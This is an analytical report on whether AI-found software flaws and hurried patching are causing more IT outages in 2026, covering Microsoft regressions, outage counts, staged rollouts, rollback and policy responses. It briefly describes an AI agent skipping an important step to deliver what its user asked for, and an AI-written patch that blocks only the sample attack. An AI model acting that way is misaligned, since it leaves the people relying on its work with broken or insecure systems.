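After Microsoft's security update of 10 November, two commands that set up Windows licenses stopped working for some administrators. One enters a product key. The other sets where a computer looks for its organization's activation server, which confirms licenses so that each computer does not have to contact Microsoft. The commands failed with error 0x80041008, "Invalid parameter", according to the notice that ManageEngine reproduces.

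The failure mainly affected organizations that set up computers with command-line tools or automated scripts. A hospital preparing 200 new laptops that week might have had to stop, while its existing computers kept working. Microsoft said computers already activated would stay activated, and an activation through such a server typically lasts up to 180 days.

Microsoft repaired the commands in updates released from 13 November. *Microsoft corrige les erreurs d’activation de Windows* (Loupia, 2026) describes the repair as an emergency release outside the monthly schedule. Organizations that needed it had to deploy a second Windows update that week, so the regression itself raised *n*.

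This security update clearly broke something, but the case supports only part of the patch velocity argument. The notice does not identify which change in the package caused the fault, so the fault may have had nothing to do with a flaw found by AI. The notice also does not show that Microsoft cut its testing short. The problem was much smaller than an outage, and an organization that waited three days before installing the November update would have avoided it.

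The October regression could do more damage. When Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, queries a database on another system, the connection is supposed to close afterwards. After the October updates, some connections stayed open and could accumulate until the server slowed down. Administrators could clear them by restarting the SQL service, but that might interrupt work in progress, and the problem could return.

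A test lasting a few days might easily miss this fault because the server slows only after running for a long time. ManageEngine dates the notice 18 November, 36 days after the update. An organization that waited 23 days, the longest delay in the earlier timing example, would have installed the update without this warning.

Some fixes also remove functions on purpose. To close a serious flaw in 2025, Microsoft removed error details from the tool that many organizations use to distribute Windows updates. It called the removal temporary, but the details were still missing in November 2026, so technicians had less information when the tool failed to synchronize.

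### Counting the outages

Available outage counts do not yet show a rise. Uptime Institute (2026) concluded in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that the number of outages per data center had fallen for the fifth year in a row, although more slowly than before. *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that 57 percent of major incidents now cost more than $100,000.

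Uptime published its analysis in May 2026, too early to cover the large Microsoft releases or the November outages. The total number of outages can also rise while the rate per data center falls. If the number of data centers grows by 10 percent and the outage rate at each falls by 5 percent, the total rises by 4.5 percent. A bad patch may not appear in this kind of count, because it can stop a bank's login page while the data center still has power and cooling.

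Surveys of technology staff cover more kinds of failure. Goldstein cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm KPMG in which 40 percent of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in basic IT systems. If disruption was already that common, the outages that reach the news are a small and unusual sample. But a single survey cannot show a trend, and respondents may differ on what counts as a disruption.

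### Why the rise might be temporary

Even if outages increase, the increase might end once organizations have repaired their old code. A given AI model can find only a limited number of flaws in that code, and a properly fixed flaw stays fixed. Levy's remark that the disruption might be only a stage fits this view.

A simple model shows how the number of discoveries could fall again. In the model, a collection of software has 10,000 flaws that the available tools could find. Programmers add 100 new ones a month, and researchers find and fix 1 percent of the flaws each month, which is also 100. A better tool then lets them find 10 percent a month. They find 1,000 flaws in the first month, about 350 a month after a year and about 170 after two. Eventually they are back to 100 a month, because they can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. In this model, a better tool causes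 a temporary surge. A lasting rise requires either more new flaws or tools that keep uncovering kinds of flaw that earlier tools could not find.

Most of the reported flaws in Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws were still waiting for a patch in November. This delay would give the surge in patches a lower peak than the surge in discoveries and make it last longer.

Testing may also catch up. CircleCI (2026), which sells tools for testing and releasing code, argues that the teams pulling ahead have invested in faster feedback and better selection of tests. Other teams still run AI-generated code through testing systems designed for the speed of human programmers. CircleCI recommends automated checking that adapts to each change, which it has an interest in selling. Its data suggest that few teams have adapted. According to *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, daily.dev's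 summary of CircleCI's analysis of more than 28 million automated runs, average activity rose 59 percent in a year, but most of that growth was in the top 5 percent of teams.

Software makers could also use AI models to check new code before releasing it. If this halved the number of new flaws, discoveries in the simple model would settle at 50 a month, below their level before the surge. Mozilla and other companies have already used AI models to search their own products for flaws, which makes routine checking plausible. It is much less certain whether checking will remove flaws faster than programmers add them.

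### Why the rise might last

Each stronger AI model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox after Mozilla had already searched it with Opus 4.6. In the simple model, each better tool adds to the 10,000 findable flaws. The total number of flaws may be finite, but if that continues, organizations could have years of surges before the flaws run out.

AI also helps programmers write more code. According to the same summary of CircleCI's report, AI-generated code breaks more often and takes longer to fix. If programmers using AI doubled the number of new flaws they created, discoveries in the model would settle at 200 a month instead of 100, even after everyone had repaired the old software. Failed releases of new features would also cause outages unrelated to security.

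DX found that code had become easier to maintain but engineers had less confidence in changing it, although these measures usually rise and fall together. Lower confidence suggests that some teams are releasing code they do not fully trust, though it does not prove that more changes will fail.

Aging systems are another reason to expect outages to continue. Geller (2026) predicts in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that businesses will struggle to upgrade them while AI continues to find serious flaws. Goldstein blames years of shortcuts and postponed maintenance, and says that company leaders have rewarded their technology teams for speed over stability. In the KPMG survey he cites, 62 percent of technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. An organization with a high *p* for these reasons will keep having failures even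 if *n* stops rising.

*Cybersecurity Monday*, a newsletter from the research company SemiAnalysis, also predicts more outages (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026). It cites the failures at the FAA and the NSA as examples of what a rushed fix can do. The FAA example is weak because the work there was a routine equipment replacement. The forecast depends mainly on the possibility that AI will break RSA, a mathematical method that many websites and software makers use to prove their identity. Organizations would then have to replace RSA quickly, and AI models would write the changes faster than people could review them.

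A migration of that size would sharply raise *n*, and probably *p* as well. But it would eventually end, so it would be a reason to expect a severe but temporary rise in outages.

The evidence that outages will become more common over the next year is stronger than the evidence for a permanent rise. Maintainers still have thousands of reported flaws to fix, and few teams have adapted their testing. In the longer term, growth in AI-written code may matter more than the discovery of old flaws, because programmers can keep adding new code indefinitely. The size of any rise is uncertain because teams can combine many of the extra fixes into fewer updates, and many failed changes never cause a serious outage.

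### What to watch in 2027

Researchers could start by running each new AI model on programs that older models have already searched. If undiscovered flaws in those programs are running out, each model should find fewer than the last. The number of CVEs is a poorer guide, because it also depends on how many programs people search and which flaws they choose to record.

The overlap between different teams' discoveries would also help to estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 150, and 100 of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 200 × 150 ÷ 100, or 300. The two teams have then found 250 of about 300. If only ten are the same, the estimate is 3,000, and most of the flaws are still undiscovered. This method assumes that the teams search independently. Similar AI models will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate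 too low.

| Indicator | If the rise is temporary | If the rise will last |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws that stronger models find in programs already searched | Fewer with each model | As many or more with each model |
| Age of the code with newly found flaws | Mostly old, while total discoveries fall | A growing share written since 2025 |
| Emergency updates per month | Fewer as the backlog shrinks | As many or more |
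| Change failure rate | Falls as testing improves | Stays high or rises while changes multiply |

One month's total will not settle the dispute. Microsoft's count of fixes fell in August, then more than doubled in September, and the drop from October to November could be just as brief.

Companies' own records would be better evidence than news reports, but they have gaps. Only 38 percent of respondents to Splunk's survey said they always identified the root cause of an incident. A company that does not find the cause cannot reliably record whether a patch caused the incident.

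National counts of outages will also vary by chance. If the United States averages 50 serious outages a year and they occur independently, the annual total will typically differ from 50 by about seven. A count of 60 in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a rise. A count of 100 would be strong evidence, provided that the people counting had not begun to include smaller failures after November 2026.

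## Ways to install fixes faster without causing more outages

Organizations had ways to reduce the risk from hurried fixes long before November 2026. They can rush fewer fixes, test them better or limit how many machines a bad one reaches. These methods all take time or money, and some can themselves interrupt a service.

### Deciding which fixes are urgent

Attackers exploit only a small percentage of known flaws, so an organization can rush the fixes for those and test the rest as usual. The simplest guide is CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. In November, for example, CISA added flaws in BroadWorks, Cisco's software for telephone companies, and in Openwave's products. Federal agencies had until 24 November to patch them, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026). The catalogue is short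 and free to use, but CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have used it against someone.

Some security teams try to predict which flaws attackers will exploit, using clues such as how common a product is and whether attack code is public. As an invented example, suppose attackers will exploit 140 of 10,000 flaws. If a method marks 5 percent of all flaws as urgent, including 80 percent of those 140, staff would rush 500 fixes instead of 10,000. But the other 28 flaws that attackers will exploit would wait for slower, routine fixes. Marking more flaws as urgent would catch some of them but would also mean more rushed changes.

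Severity scores are a weaker guide to which fixes to install first. At the June panel *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition criticized CVSS, the usual scale for rating flaws, because AI models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Ranking flaws by any method also helps little with a cumulative Windows update, because customers must install the whole update.

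Kunal Modasiya of Qualys would also rank patches by the damage they could do. He told Zorz that a team might install some patches automatically, try others on a few systems first and send others everywhere at once, depending on how much risk each patch removes and what would happen if it went wrong. For example, a browser update for office laptops could go out automatically, while a patch for a payment system would normally start on a few systems.

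### Blocking the attack before patching

A mitigation can give technicians time to test a fix. N-able sells a platform that technology firms use to manage their customers' computers remotely. According to *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat* (Jones, 2026), the company briefly disabled access to the platform and issued a fix after an independent researcher warned of critical flaws in it. Disabling access kept attackers out, but it was also a short, deliberate outage for customers.

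Narrower measures can reduce the danger from a flaw while keeping the service running. Brian Blakley, security chief at the investment firm Bellini Capital, used to work for a company that processed $50 billion a year in online payments. In *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance* (Zorz, 2026), he says that operators don't take such a platform offline just because the security team has found an urgent flaw, and that when they delay a patch, they usually do so deliberately. He would judge a team by how quickly it reduces the danger in the meantime, for instance by dividing the network so that each machine can reach only what it needs (segmentation).

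Dick O'Brien of Symantec wants organizations to measure how quickly they can mitigate an attack. He also listed controls they can set up before anyone discovers a flaw. According to Coker, these include allowing only approved programs to run, giving each account and AI agent the least access it needs, and inspecting data before it leaves a device. Such controls can also limit an attack on a flaw that has no patch.

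In the earlier timing example, a mitigation that cut the daily chance of attack tenfold changed the best delay from none to about 23 days. The benefit is smaller if the mitigation blocks only one route. WordPress closed its own upload route to Ghostscript in August, but form add-ons could still reach the flaw. A list of approved programs can also stop a newly patched version from starting until somebody adds it to the list. Managers may keep postponing the patch once a mitigation is in place, so technicians should schedule the patch when they set up the mitigation.

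### A staged rollout on 1,000 servers

A staged rollout lets an organization check a patch for faults without waiting for other companies to install it first. Technicians try the patch on a few of the organization's own machines, starting as early as the day of release.

Suppose an organization installs an urgent fix on 1,000 servers in four stages over 24 hours. The table measures exposure in server-hours, so ten unpatched servers that wait three hours add 30. For simplicity, suppose also that installation takes no time, that a fault appears on every patched server the same number of hours after installation, and that technicians notice it and stop the rollout at once.

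| Stage starts | Servers patched by then | Wait before the next stage | Exposure the wait adds | Faults the wait catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | 10 | 2 hours | 990 × 2 = 1,980 | Those that appear within 2 hours |
| Hour 2 | 100 | 6 hours | 900 × 6 = 5,400 | Those that take 2 to 8 hours |
| Hour 8 | 500 | 16 hours | 500 × 16 = 8,000 | Those that take 8 to 24 hours |
| Hour 24 | 1,000 | None | 0 | None |

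The second column also shows how many servers a bad patch can reach before technicians stop it. A patch that crashes machines within minutes, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024, would reach ten servers. A fault that takes five hours to appear would reach 100, and one that takes 12 hours would reach 500. A slow fault like the one Microsoft's October update caused in SQL Server would probably reach all 1,000.

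The three waits add 15,380 server-hours of exposure, an average of just over 15 hours per server. If all 1,000 servers waited 23 days, the exposure would be 552,000 server-hours, about 36 times as much.

Whether those 15 hours are worth it depends on the risks on each side. Suppose the patch has a 5 percent chance of hiding a serious fault. If it does, the fault has a 60 percent chance of appearing within two hours, a 20 percent chance of appearing between two and eight hours, a 10 percent chance between eight and 24 hours, and a 10 percent chance after that. With staging, a faulty patch then reaches an average of 176 servers instead of 1,000. Since one patch in 20 is faulty, staging prevents an average of about 41 servers per patch from breaking.

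In return, the organization accepts about 641 extra server-days of exposure. If one break-in does as much damage as ten broken servers, staging is worthwhile as long as each unpatched server's chance of a break-in is below about 0.64 percent per day. An internal accounting server would normally be far below that level, but a public web server might be above it on the day attackers learn of a flaw like PHP2Shell.

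The organization can reduce the danger by patching internet-facing servers early. Suppose only 50 of its servers accept connections from the internet. If they were spread evenly through the stages, they would account for about 770 server-hours of exposure. Patching five of them in the first stage and the other 45 in the second would cut that to 90. But a fault that takes more than two hours to appear would then reach all 50 and could take down the public website.

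If a patch has a fault that affects only one server in 50, testing it first on ten servers picked at random will miss the fault 82 percent of the time, and even testing it on 100 will miss it 13 percent of the time. Technicians should therefore pick at least one server of each important type for the first stage, including the oldest and the busiest.

### The objection that staging leaves systems open

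A security team could object that even 24 hours is too long, since the first reported attempts to use PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after disclosure. Goldstein, the former Chicago official, said the NSA told organizations to patch PHP immediately or go offline. Representative Jim Himes said after the outages that the fast pace of patching is vital even if it causes more outages.

This is a good argument against long waits, but it doesn't rule out installing patches in stages. With the same four groups and waits of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, the organization would finish in five and a quarter hours and add about 3,150 server-hours of exposure, a fifth of the original figure. It would still catch a patch that crashed servers at once, but a fault that took longer than five and a quarter hours to appear would reach every server.

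If an attack starts within 19 minutes, even patching everything at once may be too slow, because servers have to download the patch and often restart. The organization needs to block the attack first or take the exposed servers offline. If it can do neither, patching all its public servers at once and the rest in stages may be the right choice.

Staging also accounts for little of the usual delay. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch a critical flaw in 2025, so an organization that completed a staged rollout in one day would be much faster than most. It could keep the pace Himes wants by shortening approvals and the wait for a maintenance window.

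### Automatic reversal

Software that manages a rollout can check the patched servers every few minutes. If too many fail, it stops the rollout and restores the old version without waiting for a person to notice.

It is hard to decide how many failures are too many. If one server in 1,000 normally fails in any given hour, 500 servers will have about eight failures in 16 hours even with a perfect patch. A fixed limit of five would therefore reverse most good patches at that stage. Comparing the patched servers with the unpatched ones over the same hours works better. This is easy in the third stage of the example, where the two groups are the same size, but after the last stage no unpatched servers remain.

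Some changes are hard to reverse, as CrowdStrike found in 2024 and Microsoft in November 2026.

Rolling back a patch also restores the flaw it fixed, and attackers may by then have studied the patch to find that flaw. Technicians should therefore keep any mitigation in place until they have installed a corrected patch.

### Test copies and automated tests

A test copy runs the same software and settings as a live system but serves no customers. Technicians patch the copy first, then send it a recording of real traffic to see whether anything breaks. A full copy can nearly double equipment costs, and if it contains real customer data, thieves have a second place to steal that data from.

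Companies save money by making the test copy of their systems smaller, but a small copy can miss important faults, as happened when Microsoft tested the July update. A few test machines of the largest type, running at peak load with some neighboring machines switched off, would have been much closer to the conditions of 12 November.

Testing a fix on a copy of one system can also miss failures between systems. On 17 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox Business that many institutions were patching newly identified flaws and that their systems were "not coming back as expected in all cases". In some cases, he said, the handoff from one system to another had failed. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that he was explaining the outages at banks, technology companies and airlines, and that he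 linked them to flaws defenders had found with AI. This claim was broader than his statement about PHP at the NSA, and the quoted remarks do not identify a fix that failed at any particular company. If he was right about the handoffs, a bank needs to test its login program's connections to its payment and account systems as well as the program itself.

Automated tests are easy to repeat, so a team can run thousands of them on every patch. But they check only for problems their writers thought of, which is why CrowdStrike's checking tool missed the error in the 2024 update.

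AI models can write extra tests and look for conflicts before a rollout. Modasiya expects AI to help more with the whole workflow than with any single step, because people still have to make decisions at each stage. A model that writes both a patch and its tests may make the same mistake in both, so a separate model or a person should write some of the tests.

### Patches written by AI

Some AI tools also write fixes. Kate Charlet of Google told the June panel about the company's CodeMender tool, which looks for flaws and drafts patches for them.

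An AI-written patch has to remove the flaw and keep the software working, and it can do one without the other. In the imaginary library that opens compressed files, a model could remove the flaw by rejecting every compressed file, which would make the library useless. It could also reject only the exact false length used in the sample attack, and an attacker could still get in by using a different false length.

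A fair evaluation would therefore try the original attack and many variations of it, and run the project's existing tests. It would also open thousands of ordinary files with the patched and unpatched versions and compare the results. This comparison is probably the only check that would reveal a problem with files from the old accounting program that writes slightly wrong lengths, because the project's tests are unlikely to include them.

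AI discovery makes it easier to check whether a patch fixes the flaw. Schwartz warned the panel that Mythos produces working exploit code for each flaw it finds, so the danger is immediate. But a maintainer can run the same code against a proposed patch to see whether the attack still works.

A large number of patched vulnerabilities is poor evidence that AI-written patches are good. Anthropic's business customers patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but that figure does not show how many of the patches caused a regression or left part of a flaw open. The share of patches that programmers later had to revise or withdraw would be more useful. Beattie and colleagues put that share at 18 percent for patches issued around 2000.

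Checking the patches also takes people. Schwartz said that many executives and investors expect AI to reduce security staff, but that good security often needs more staff as well as more AI. He described one company that was finding 40 flaws a day. If a programmer needed an hour to review each patch, the company would need five full-time reviewers. Goldstein wants a person who understands the system to approve every change, because an AI agent may skip an important step to deliver what its user asked for.

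Writing fixes faster would shorten only part of the process. Artifex took about six and a half weeks to release six Ghostscript fixes, even though it had received a draft of each.

### Keeping a failure local

An organization can divide a large service into independent groups of servers. If technicians patch one group at a time, a bad patch stops the service only for the customers that group serves. This separation also slows down an attacker who has broken into one part of the network.

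Separate groups could have kept some of the overload in the Microsoft outage from spreading. But every gateway had the defect, so any group that became busy enough could still have failed.

Dividing servers into separate groups is expensive because the groups can't share spares. Suppose a service needs 100 servers at peak times and its owner wants it to survive the loss of any five. A single pool needs 105 servers. Ten separate groups, each needing ten servers, must have five spares each in case all five failures hit the same group, for a total of 150.

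Dividing a network can itself cause an outage, because technicians may cut a connection that a forgotten program needs. Practicing a switch to spare equipment is also risky. Goldstein lists a disaster-recovery test among the causes of the November outages, along with the months-old fix and the router installation. Such practice is still worth doing at a quiet hour, because otherwise an organization won't learn whether its spare system works until a real failure.

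### Replacing old equipment

Replacing old equipment removes flaws that no vendor will fix. Newer equipment still receives patches, and its owners can usually find people who know how to maintain it. At the June panel, Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America described the surge in AI-found flaws as a reckoning with decades of neglected maintenance, in which organizations had put new tools on top of old systems.

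But the FAA's outage happened during this kind of work. Where possible, technicians can reduce the risk by running the old and new devices side by side, moving a little traffic to the new one and keeping the old one ready to take over. This requires space, power and staff for both.

Charlet said that organizations could also get AI defenses sooner by moving to cloud services, where the provider installs the patches. A small company that moves gains specialists it could not afford to hire, but it also comes to depend on the provider's changes. When Microsoft's email service failed in November, customers could do little but wait.

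Goldstein thinks companies should discuss spending on maintenance as seriously as spending on new products. He admits that the benefit will not show up in any report to managers, because it consists of outages that don't happen.

### Coordinating the release of fixes

Schwartz said that companies used to handling a few patches a week now faced dozens across every major piece of software they depend on. If vendors agreed to spread out their release dates, their customers would have a steadier load. If a bank can test 20 patches a week and 60 arrive on the same Monday, the last 20 will wait two weeks before testing starts. If the vendors release 20 a week instead, the bank can start on each batch as it arrives.

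The last 20 flaws stay open for the same time either way, but attackers cannot study an unreleased patch. The benefit therefore depends on secrecy, and details of PHP2Shell leaked before the planned date. Secrecy also helps less if attackers' own AI models can find the flaw without seeing the patch.

Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast wanted operators of critical infrastructure to get early access to advanced models so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. She argued that AI companies should not decide alone who gets this access. Giving more organizations early warning of particular flaws would help them prepare, but each additional recipient could leak the details.

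The US government already has a clearinghouse for such flaws. The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, under the June executive order on AI, to combine findings from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), its role is mainly to coordinate, and it does not order companies to fix flaws. At the launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. A central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to attackers, so it needs strong protection.

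In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a Gold Eagle tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps confirm whether flaws are real, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). This could save maintainers some of the checking that slowed repairs in 2026. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch or mitigate first.

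Companies may also hesitate to share what they know. Trivedi told the June panel that companies would need legal protection before reporting their own security failures openly, and Schwartz urged Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

### Responses in Washington after the outages

On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton as chair of the White House task force on AI. They acknowledged that testing and installing patches can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. The senators asked for AI tools to find flaws, develop and test fixes, and block attacks. They also wanted CISA to speed up the use of these tools in banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies.

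The senators also proposed a national "grand challenge" to show how far AI could cut the time between finding a critical flaw and protecting systems against it. Rewarding only speed would encourage the haste that many people blamed for the outages, so the organizers would also need to count the working systems that each tool broke.

The next day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a bipartisan bill to create a review board for cybersecurity and AI. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and stronger coordination between CISA and technology providers. The new board could take over the work of the vacant Cyber Safety Review Board. It would need access to change records from Chase, United and Apple to determine whether rushed patches caused any of their outages.

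Sean Cairncross lost his job as White House national cyber director that same week, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House national cyber director after tech outages* (Rozen, 2026). President Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. Clayton is doing the job until the Senate confirms Davies, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). A former CISA official told Sabin that the outages had exposed the administration's weakness in communicating about cybersecurity.

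CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the data company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). News of the nomination came by 10 November, before the outages began. Two weeks later, LoSapio faced opposition from both parties, and Nick Andersen was still acting director.

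McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and offers less help to operators of critical infrastructure than it used to. It also had no place on the White House's AI task force at the start of November. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA.

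Small utilities and hospitals are most at risk of outages from faster patching because they can seldom afford their own test copies of their systems or spare groups of servers. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wants CISA to help federal agencies find flaws and install patches, which would require staff as well as software. By late November, the agency had about 400 candidates in its hiring process and planned to hire at least 600 more.
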